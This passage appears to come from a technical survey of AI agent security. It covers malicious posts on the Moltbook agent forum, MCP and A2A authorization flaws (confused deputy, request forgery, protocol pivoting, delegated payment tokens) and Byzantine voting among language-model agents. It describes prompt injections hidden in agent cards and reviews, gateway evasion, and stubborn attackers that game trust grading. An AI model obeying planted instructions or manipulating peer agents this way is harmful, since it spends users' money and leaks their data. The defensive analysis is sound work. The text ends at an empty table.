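Attackers did use the forum this way. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. The model labelled 18.28% of them harmful, but most of these fell into a "manipulative" category that 10a Labs concedes may be too broad. The 1.48% labelled malicious is a more reliable figure, because a security expert reviewed those posts by hand. They ranged from ordinary cryptocurrency scams to attempts to steal keys or get agents to install untrusted skills. An agent that read 50 posts at random would have had a 53% chance of seeing at least one malicious post. 10a Labs measured only exposure, so the number of agents that obeyed is unknown.

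The voting system offered little protection. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments.

### Three questions about identity

Moltbook did not keep three questions separate: whether an account is an agent, who owns it, and whether it is the same agent as before. At launch, the site did not check whether an account was an agent. The post on X was meant to show who owned the account, and the token was meant to show that the agent was the same one as before.

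None of these checks can replace another. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person, a simple script and an agent can all hold the same valid credential. A person with an agent's token could write that agent's posts by hand, and a genuine agent could post with a token stolen from another agent.

Even if a token has not been stolen, it is weak evidence that the agent behind the account is the same. The owner can replace the model or rewrite the file that defines the agent's personality, and the account keeps its reputation. Other users may not notice the change from the writing. Li found that accounts had no consistent style. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) found that agents repeated themselves more than Reddit users did, but also resembled one another more. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) leaves the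 stability of individual accounts for later work.

Ownership determines what a headcount is worth. Wiz found about 17,000 owners in the database, which gives

1,500,000 / 17,000 ≈ 88 agents per owner.

This average is a poor measure of the typical owner. Moltbook did not limit sign-ups, so one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. If a single script had created 500,000 accounts, the average for everyone else would fall to about 59. An agent could also register before anyone claimed it, so many accounts probably had no owner, which would fit the low share of human-verified agents in June. The number of accounts therefore mostly reflects how long people left their scripts running. Even 17,000 may overstate the number of people, because one person can open several accounts on X. Activity is a better guide. Lai and colleagues found that 181,585 agents, about 6% of those registered,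 had posted or commented by mid-June.

Because accounts are easy to create, one party can also pose as many, which Microsoft Research called a Sybil attack. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments up to 5 February, almost all of them on 5 February itself. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four, although their comments were more varied than usual, which is some evidence against this. The new tokens had not prevented this activity because the accounts were using the site as registered members.

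In February, Moltbook added a puzzle to keep people out. To post, an account has to solve a lobster-themed maths problem, written in garbled text, within a time limit that suits a language model better than a person. 10a Labs notes that people can solve it by hand or give it to a model. Xu and colleagues find that many similar tests are even weaker, because a ten-line script can solve them without a language model. They propose a timed, multi-round test of action, reasoning and memory. This should exclude simple scripts, but a person could still have an agent pass the test and then dictate what it posts.

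The puzzle also doesn't establish ownership or continuity. Someone with a stolen token can solve it, and one operator can solve it for a thousand agents. Its main benefit may be that every post takes slightly more work. On 31 January, before the puzzle existed, one account published 4,999 posts in one minute.

### How autonomous were the posts?

Moltbook became famous because agents there seemed to debate their own consciousness, found a religion about crustaceans and write manifestos against humanity. Many observers saw it as a preview of agent societies. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the interaction loop, but Fortune (2026) reported Wiz's conclusion that it was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ownership data can't show which description is right, because one person can own 88 agents that all run autonomously.

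Li tried to distinguish autonomous from human-prompted posting by the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts it at irregular times. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li classed accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes, including consciousness and the religion, and none was clearly autonomous.

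The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. The heartbeat makes an agent check the site regularly, but the agent may decide not to post. If it posts after each check with probability *p*, independently each time, the coefficient of variation is

√(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts after half of its checks scores 0.71 even without human involvement. It would have to post after more than 75% of its checks to count as autonomous. Interruptions also raise the score. An agent that otherwise posts exactly every four hours scores 1.45 if one interval in twenty lasts 44 hours, perhaps because its owner's computer was off. Scripts can also look irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent accounts, many of which posted in bursts too fast for any person.

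Li validates the method mainly with data from the restart after the breach, when 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, so an early return suggests an attentive owner but doesn't show who wrote the posts. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on.

Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 agent owners and found that 94% had changed their agent's set-up, about two thirds of them at least weekly. In interviews, some owners described supplying books and personal interests, then waiting to see what the agent would do with them. The owners surveyed had unusually distinctive agents, and Moltbook does not record who drafted a post, so people could have written some posts themselves. Most plausibly, though, people often chose the personality and subject matter, and software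 wrote many of the posts without anyone approving each one.

That would make the agents fairly autonomous, but it doesn't make them a society. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts and that in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) allows that agents' social behaviour may look very different from human conversation. Spam was also common, and *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) discarded 58% of the posts it collected from the first 12 days as automated token minting.

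The dispute matters less for security because, as 10a Labs argues, a malicious post is just as dangerous to the agents that read it whether a person or a program wrote it.

### Ordinary failures and new ones

Several of Moltbook's failures could have happened on any website. The database had no access rules, the tokens and private messages were readable, and nothing limited sign-ups. All of these have standard remedies, and Moltbook fixed the database flaws in just over three hours.

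Other weaknesses exist because the readers are agents. They fetch instructions from a server they do not control, may obey text they were only meant to read, and can act on it through their owners' accounts. These weaknesses also make the ordinary ones worse. An intruder who can edit posts on a human forum can deface it or spread lies, but the same access on Moltbook could expose thousands of agents to commands they are able to carry out.

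Repairing the database did not fix these weaknesses, since any registered account could still post an injection. Owners could address the risk from the remote instruction file by keeping a reviewed copy and updating it by hand. The risk from posts is harder to address because agents join the network to read what strangers write.

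## MCP and A2A: how agents pass authority to one another

Moltbook's tokens only had to show which account was posting. When one agent asks another to book a hotel room, the second agent also needs to determine whose money the first is spending and how much. Agents use A2A to find other agents and hand them tasks, and MCP to call tools, such as a reservation system's search function.

Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM merged a competing protocol into it that August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the standard. A2A is at version 1.0, and MCP reached its fifth version on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits had by then passed 400 million downloads a month. Automated builds presumably account for many of those downloads.

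### One hotel booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks a travel agent for a room in Lisbon. The travel agent passes the job to a booking company's hotel agent, which reserves the room in the company's reservation system.

The travel agent first has to find the hotel agent. Under A2A, each agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a short file at a standard address on the operator's website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description, version, capabilities, skills, input and output formats, and the addresses where it accepts requests. A signature is optional.

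Without a signature, the travel agent can tell at most which website the card came from. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reports two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks described. In one, a card imitates a trusted agent's card but sends the work to a different address. In the other, a card's description hides a prompt injection, which the travel agent's model reads while choosing which agent to use.

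A2A 1.0 specifies how to sign a card. The publisher first rewrites the card in a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that copies of the same card always have the same bytes. The publisher then signs those bytes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect a later change. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, operators may sign their cards and clients should verify any signature they find. Verification does little to protect a client that also accepts unsigned cards, because whoever alters a card can also remove its signature.

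An attacker can also publish their own card and sign it correctly. Ghumare therefore distinguishes integrity, which a signature establishes, from identity. The travel agent's owner still has to decide which organisations' keys to accept, and A2A has no standard registry to consult. Even a trusted signer may describe its agent's skills incorrectly.

Next, the travel agent has to authenticate itself, typically by sending an access token with each request. It gets the token through OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without giving it their password. The hotel agent can check that the token is genuine and has not expired. It usually has to assume that the sender is the party the token was issued to, because most such tokens work for whoever holds them, as did the keys that leaked from Moltbook. *Back to the Future*, an undated post by the US standards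 agency NIST, recommends an extension that makes the sender prove it holds a private key, so that a copied token is useless by itself.

The travel agent then sends its task message, which can be ordinary text, such as a request for a double room for two nights at no more than 200 euros. The hotel agent opens a numbered task and reports its status, such as working, completed or rejected. It can check whether a caller may open a task or read an existing one. Ghumare adds that knowing a task's number should not be enough to read the task. An agent should also give the same answer for a forbidden task as for one that does not exist, or outsiders could find out which tasks exist.

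Neither agent can check the meaning of the text. The hotel agent assumes that the user wants this room, and the travel agent assumes that the hotel agent's reply is true. A2A does not describe what the hotel agent does internally, so the travel agent may not learn that a third company did the work.

Finally, the hotel agent calls the reservation system through the MCP server in front of it. A separate authorization server issues the tokens for these calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification does not cover how the authorization server works internally. The MCP server can check that a token came from the right authorization server, is still valid and was meant for this MCP server. But authorization in MCP is optional, as the login-software company WorkOS points out, and many servers that do use it fail to check which server a token was meant for.

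The tool call also contains arguments, here a hotel, dates and a price. Syed (2026) writes in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft for the internet's main standards body, that two assumptions often fail. The agent's software trusts the server to keep a tool's effects within bounds, and the server trusts the arguments to come from an authorised caller that has vetted its inputs. The arguments come from a language model, so anyone who can influence what the model reads may be able to influence the call.

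### What changed in MCP in July 2026

In the previous version of MCP, a client opened a session with a server and attached the session ID to every later call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement explains that each call now contains everything the server needs, so any of an operator's machines can answer it. Each call also repeats the operation and the tool's name in its header, where a security gateway can read them without opening the message. Servers must reject a call whose header and body don't match, because a caller could otherwise get past the gateway by naming a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body.

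Removing sessions has a security drawback. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers. Meiri, a security researcher at the network company Akamai, agrees but says the revision also removes major older weaknesses.

Two examples in the announcement support Kale's point. In the first, a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can give the model a reference number to pass back later. Planted text might make the model reveal that number or swap it for another, so the server has to check each time that the caller's token covers that basket. In the second, a server asks the user to confirm deleting three files. It sends the client a record of the job, which the client returns with the user's answer. The record is a lightly encoded, unsigned list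 of files, so a server that trusted whatever came back could delete files the user never approved.

The revision also tightens authorization in six places. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that none of the ideas is new and that their value lies in making existing trust relationships explicit. When an agent deals with several authorization servers, its client may mistake one server's response for another's and send a login code to the wrong place. To prevent this, an authorization server can now include its identifier in the response, and the client must compare it with the one it expected. Another change ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them.

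The comparison is not always possible because authorization servers may still omit the identifier, although the announcement says a later version is expected to make clients reject responses without it. The Model Context Protocol draft text also warns that the check gives no protection if the client learned the expected identifier from a source it had not validated. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the changes, so a server described as supporting MCP may not perform all the current checks.

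### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let its compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, write usage statistics to a system directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

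The compiler served both the company and the user, and it used the company's permission to carry out the user's request. Hardy's remedy was to have users pass a permission along with the file name. This user had no permission for the billing file, so the attack would have failed.

Restricting each token to a single server applies the same principle. Suppose the hotel agent also uses another company's map server and sends it a token with each call. If the reservation server accepts that token too, the map company can make bookings as the hotel agent. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, traces the July requirements to failures of this kind. Since June 2025, MCP has required clients to name the intended server when they request a token, but the name doesn't prevent this misuse if the server never checks it, which is why the missing checks that WorkOS describes matter.

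A language model is harder to secure than the compiler. The compiler's developers could have attached the right permission to each operation because their code showed which file name came from the user. When the hotel agent decides to email a guest list, its developers can't reliably tell whether the idea came from the travel agent or from a hotel review it read. Hardy's remedy therefore works between an agent and a tool, but not between two passages in the same model's input.

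### The flaw that Google, JPMorgan and others fixed

In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had repaired the same type of flaw in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who wrote the Syed draft, had reported all five flaws.

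The servers accepted all or part of a web address from an agent and fetched it without checking where it led. Anyone who could steer the agent could therefore choose what the server contacted, including systems on the organisation's internal network. Such systems often answer requests because they come from inside the network. This made the server a confused deputy, since whoever steered the agent could use the access that the server had because of its location.

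On 30 July, the US government's vulnerability database disclosed a flaw in MCP Toolbox for Databases, Google's software for connecting agents to databases (NVD, *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, 2026). The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0.

Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and listed no reported exploitation in its scoring. Google's advisory credits Mohiuddin, but the details for JPMorgan and Weaviate come from Mohiuddin's own account. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents. One checked each address against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. Mohiuddin says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

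Similar flaws had already appeared elsewhere. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026) describes one from May in the MCP Registry, which blocked some types of internal address but missed others. GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026) describes another in ToolHive, a program that runs every MCP server in an isolated container. ToolHive's own code for contacting remote servers ran outside those containers.

Syed's draft recommends that servers check the real destination when they connect and again after every redirect. Operators should also restrict outgoing connections at the operating-system level, so that one mistake in the server's code is not enough for an attack to succeed. Zero trust adds a defence by making internal systems demand a credential even from callers on their own network.

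The draft also describes how such an attack could continue when the deceived agent delegates a task over A2A. The receiving agent trusts the request as it would any other from that agent, and may then deal with an outside company under the deceived agent's identity. Zero trust here means checking where the authority for a task came from, as well as which agent delivered it.

### Is "protocol pivoting" a new class of attack?

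Mohiuddin calls this movement between protocols "protocol pivoting". The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) presents it as a new class of attack, arguing that each protocol's security model assumes the protocol operates alone. The MCP server receives a permitted tool call and the A2A agent receives a request from a genuine peer, but neither can detect that text from the tool call prompted the request. Mohiuddin also predicted that if the problem was structural, teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it, and regards the five fixes as confirmation.

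The argument against treating protocol pivoting as new is that every part of the attack is familiar. Google classified its flaw as server-side request forgery, an existing category. Security engineers already use the term "lateral movement" when an intruder exploits the trust between systems to move from one to the next, and Mohiuddin's own June draft calls protocol pivoting a lateral-movement pattern.

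The five fixes are also weak evidence for the prediction. Request forgery is common in ordinary web software, so unrelated teams would probably introduce it even if MCP had no structural problem. A better test would compare how often it occurs in MCP servers and in similar web services. The published accounts of the fixes describe only the unsafe fetch, not any further step into A2A.

Protocol pivoting therefore looks like a known form of attack in a new setting. Mohiuddin's practical advice is more convincing than the claim that the attack is new, because a team that reviews its MCP servers and A2A agents separately can approve both and miss the path between them.

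### Passing on 200 euros instead of a password

Suppose the user who wants a room in Lisbon lets the travel agent spend up to 500 euros. The travel agent asks an authorization server for a narrower token to give the hotel agent, instead of sharing the user's own login. This token allows payments of up to 200 euros to one hotel for ten minutes.

| | The user's login | The narrowed token |
|---|---|---|
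| Most the hotel agent can spend | Whatever the account allows | 200 euros |
| Whom it can pay | Anyone the account can pay | One hotel |
| When access ends | When the user changes the password | After ten minutes |
| Effect of cancelling it | Cuts off every program that uses the login | Cuts off the hotel agent only |
| What the payment record shows | The user paid | The hotel agent paid, on authority from the user through the travel agent |

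The basic rule is that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. But comparing each new token with the original limit is not enough. Three tokens of 200 euros are each below 500, yet together they allow

3 × 200 = 600 euros.

The authorization server therefore has to reserve money when it issues each token. The first token leaves 300 euros and the second leaves 100, so the server refuses the third. If a token expires unused, the server can release the money reserved for it after confirming that no payment is still in progress.

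The payment service also has to keep a running total of spending for each token. A signed token does not change when someone uses it, so the hotel agent could otherwise present it for two payments of 120 euros, each below the 200-euro limit.

Cancelling a token is harder than letting it expire. A payment service can check the token's signature quickly without contacting the authorization server, but this check doesn't detect cancellations. If the user cancels a ten-minute token after three minutes, it keeps working for another seven. Checking with the authorization server before every payment closes this gap, but it blocks all payments whenever that server is down. The authorization server also has to record which tokens were derived from which. Otherwise, the user could cancel the travel agent's 500-euro token and leave the hotel agent's 200-euro token valid.

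The same links provide the record of who delegated to whom. The authorization server should write that record, because a hotel agent could misstate whom it works for, either deliberately or because it was deceived. In the relay attack on Microsoft's platform, the target could identify only the intermediary. A verified chain would have shown whether anyone with authority over the data had made the request.

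Some of the necessary standards exist. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, which replace broad permissions such as "payments" with detailed ones. It also points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development for passing authority down a chain of agents and narrowing it along the way. A2A leaves payment to separate protocols, so a payment service has to enforce the 200-euro limit.

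A short-lived token can expire before a long task is finished. If the ten-minute token expires, the hotel agent can mark its A2A task as needing authorization, and the travel agent can pass the request up to the user. Ghumare says the new credential should travel outside the chain of agents, because every agent in the chain can read messages passed along it, and that approval for one interruption should not cover later ones.

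Frequent requests can also cause what NIST calls consent fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts click "allow" without reading. Refresh tokens avoid the prompts by letting a program obtain new access tokens on its own, but anyone who steals a refresh token can keep access past the ten-minute limit. Under MCP's July revision, clients should also keep the permissions they have already requested when they ask for more. This prevents a long task from losing access halfway through, but it tends to increase the client's authority during the task.

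### NIST's project on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Three of these standards are relevant to the hotel booking. OpenID Connect establishes which user logged in, and OAuth conveys what the travel agent may do for that user. SPIFFE gives a running program its own cryptographic identity, so a company can tell its travel agent from other software on its network.

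The concept paper consists largely of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's approval. They also ask whether a user may see the combined result when an agent merges data from several sources. The same problem arises in the office example, where each of the two agents is harmless on its own.

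The initial project covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It would help the user's company manage its own travel agent, but not decide whether to trust a stranger's hotel agent. Starting there is sensible because a company controls its own agents' credentials and logs, but it postpones the main problem of open networks.

Comments closed on 2 April. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives the status as soliciting comments. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI". Booth and colleagues planned a practice guide with tested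 example systems, but the page does not yet list one.

NIST's follow-up post criticises companies and individuals for sharing their own passwords and long-lived keys with agents. It argues that each agent needs its own identity, bound to the person or system that operates it. This is harder for consumers, because a shop may be unable to tell an agent from the customer whose password it uses.

### What authentication cannot show

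Suppose every check in the hotel booking works. The card has a valid signature from a company the user trusts, the token is genuine, and the reservation server confirms that the token was meant for it. While comparing hotels, the hotel agent reads a review with a planted instruction and books a worse room for 199 euros. The reservation server accepts the booking because the request is permitted and comes from the right agent. Authentication identifies the agent but does not establish why it made the request, and a deceived agent still has valid credentials. In *OMNI-LEAK*, too, the agents that leaked the data were genuine.

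Asking the agent to state its reasons adds little, because the same deceived model would write them. Limits work better if someone sets them before the agent reads any untrusted text. The 200-euro ceiling holds even if the review completely deceives the hotel agent.

Restricting the token to one hotel does not protect the user if a manipulated search result led the travel agent to choose the attacker's hotel. The token would still have a valid signature and authorize the payment. The user's original limit caps the loss at 500 euros, but it does not limit what information the agent can disclose. If the booking requires a passport number, a deceived agent can pass it on without spending anything. Controlling where data may go requires limits inside the agent itself, which designs such as CaMeL are meant to provide.

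## Agents that vote: Byzantine fault tolerance applied to language models

A deceived agent with valid credentials passes every identity check. To limit the damage, the booking company could run five hotel agents, let each choose a room, and book only a room that most of them choose. Engineers of distributed systems use this kind of redundancy against Byzantine faults, in which a component behaves arbitrarily and may send conflicting information to different peers. An agent that follows an injected instruction has such a fault, even if its owner is honest.

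### The Byzantine generals

Byzantine fault tolerance takes its name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several generals camped around a city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. Each general can report an opinion by taking a turn as commander, so the problem reduces to one commander sending an order to the rest, the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave.

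Three generals exchanging unsigned messages cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, while the second reports having received "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must obey the order to attack. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, and so must always attack on receiving "attack". By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives "retreat" must always retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things by sending them different orders.

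Larger groups have the same problem. If some method let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors, three generals could each play the parts of a third of them. They would then have a way to cope with one traitor, which is impossible. So *n* generals can tolerate *f* traitors only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can agree on an order even if one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received, then follows the majority among the commander's order and the two that the other lieutenants report. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two copies of the true order. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same decision. Tolerating more traitors takes more rounds, and the number of messages per order grows quickly, from 9 among four generals to 156 among seven,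 who can tolerate two traitors.

Signatures remove the ambiguity because the second lieutenant can't invent a "retreat" order without the commander's signature, and a commander who signs two different orders leaves proof of it. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signatures, the generals can solve the problem however many traitors there are. Agents that sign their messages can protect themselves in the same way against peers that misreport what others said.

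Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees agreement but not correctness. Loyal generals who believe the same false report will agree on the same bad plan. Designers also have to choose *f*, the number of faulty agents the system can tolerate, in advance. For five hotel agents the bound allows *f* = 1, which is reasonable if they fail independently. But if all five read the same hotel review containing a planted instruction, all five could fail at once.

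### Can language models reach agreement?

In the Byzantine generals problem, the loyal generals follow a fixed algorithm. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language-model agents could agree without such an algorithm. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, had up to 50 rounds to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Every agent saw every proposal, and none had a reason to prefer any number. A run succeeded if at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop while all honest agents held the same number, and at least one honest agent had started with that number.

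Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Just mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. The researchers then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B, and a single one made the success rate collapse. Most of these groups ran out of time, and few settled on a bad value. For a payment, running out of time is safer than agreeing on a bad value, but it lets one agent block every decision.

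These groups had at most three malicious agents, which is within the bound, so the theorem does not explain their failures. It guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, and the agents were improvising instead of following one.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave the agents part of such an algorithm. Their 15 honest agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and played a similar game. Under the bound, they could have tolerated seven malicious agents. In one set of tests, they agreed in 1 of 10 runs with two malicious agents and in 3 of 10 with four. Anand and Pappas then used ordinary code to discard the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest, and the agents agreed in all ten runs with either number of attackers. Ten runs are too few for exact rates, but the contrast is clear. The filter also worked when it discarded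 six proposals from each end against only two or four attackers, which matters because a defender rarely knows the true number. On a second network, where agents saw only some of the others' proposals, they mostly agreed without the filter, and it added little.

This is a good argument for running the agreement procedure in ordinary code and leaving only the proposals to the models. However, the test was an easy one, because the attackers did not know about the filter and always pushed towards the extremes. An attacker that proposed plausible numbers could get past the filter. The filter also works only for answers that can be sorted from low to high, such as prices, and not for a choice of hotel or a plan.

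A team's structure also affects how well it tolerates faulty agents. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) made some agents in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o teams faulty and measured how much accuracy the teams lost. Teams arranged in a chain lost 23.7 points, flat teams 10.5, and teams with a higher-level agent 5.5. The paper attributes the smaller loss to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of the same answer and can catch an error in one of them. This presumably works only if the higher-level agent is not itself faulty.

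### What a shared mistake does to a vote

Suppose five agents each err 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when at least three of them err:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

So the vote errs about 0.9% of the time. Now suppose half of each agent's errors have a shared cause, such as a misleading page that all five read. In 5% of cases, all five are wrong together. In the other 95%, each errs separately about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall rate at 10%, and a majority errs about 0.13% of the time. The vote's error rate is then

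0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.051

or 5.1%. That is six times as high as before, although no agent has become less accurate. More agents barely help, because even a thousand of them would fail together in 5% of cases.

Researchers measure this dependence as a correlation between errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The example implies a correlation of about 0.47. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured an average of 0.46 among 15 models on a mix of fairly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The correlation in the example is therefore realistic, though close to the highest of these measurements.

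Kohli translates the correlation φ into a number of effective votes, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as *k* correlated ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only about 7% of the shortfall, and human annotators had 5.8 effective votes on the same data.

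Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even across companies. This is probably partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but shared errors undermine a vote whatever their cause.

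The mathematics also limits what diversity can achieve. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from the probability that two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation ρ are both wrong:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Tests of 15 open-weight models used classifiers that read each model's internal activations to tell whether it treats a claim as true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If two models each err 10% of the time, the lower correlation would reduce the rate at which both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.0%. In the tests, both models accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family.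 With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%), more than twice the share the pairwise correlations predicted. No weighting of these models' votes could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. But 17 is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a unanimous failure.

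These figures all describe non-adversarial errors on benchmarks. Deliberate attacks may well produce more correlated failures, because an attacker chooses the text and can test it on the available models first. The worm in *AgentWorm* worked on all five models tested. Giving the agents different evidence may help more. For example, one hotel agent could read reviews while another saw only prices, locations and the user's request, so a planted review could not reach both directly.

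Another partial check is to ask each agent about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. An agent that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so the check exposes some shared errors even if nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues point out that the check misses agents that are consistently wrong.

### One stubborn agent

Agents that discuss a question before voting can lose any independence they had. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker that never changes its position and keeps arguing for it. In a September 2026 idw press release, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem*, Abedini explains that such an attacker uses only the channels that every agent is supposed to use, without taking over other agents or changing their instructions.

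The paper applies a model that sociologists developed for groups of people. In each round, an agent combines its initial opinion, its current opinion and the opinions of its neighbours. Its opinion *b* eventually settles at

*b* = (1 − ψ)*s* + ψ*m*

Here *s* is the agent's initial opinion, *m* is the weighted average of its neighbours' final opinions, and ψ is how much the agent yields to its neighbours.

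Take five honest agents and one attacker, with ψ = 0.5 and equal attention to all neighbours. Score the attacker's claim as 1 and the honest agents' initial opinion as 0. If the attacker is the hub through which all messages pass, the others hear nobody else, so *m* = 1 and they settle at 0.5. If everyone talks to everyone, each honest agent hears the attacker and four honest peers:

*b* = 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8*b*), so *b* ≈ 0.17

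If the attacker is one of the agents around an honest hub, the honest agents move by only 0.08 on average. But if the honest agents yield completely (ψ = 1), a single stubborn attacker eventually moves them all to 1 in each of the three networks.

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on groups of six agents, using six different language models. The agents discussed common-sense questions and choices of software tools for ten rounds. An attacker at the hub turned 65% of initially correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 33% for an attacker in the fully connected network and 24% for one at the edge. The researchers fitted the sociological model to the earlier rounds and used it to predict the last three, where it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs.

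One attacker among six is within the Byzantine bound, so open-ended discussion again did worse than a fixed procedure could have. If the agents had submitted their answers before talking, a majority vote would have defeated the attacker whenever at least four of the five honest agents started out right. The results also show that compromising the agent at the top of a hierarchy does the most damage, although that agent can also catch other agents' errors. An orchestrator usually occupies this position.

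Making honest agents more stubborn generally protects them but makes legitimate agreement harder. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried trust scores, where the system's owner grades each agent on ten questions with known answers and tells the others how much weight to give it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. In the last two columns, the attacker answers the ten grading questions correctly and then starts lying.

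| Model | No defence | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, attacker games the grading | Updated scores, attacker games the grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
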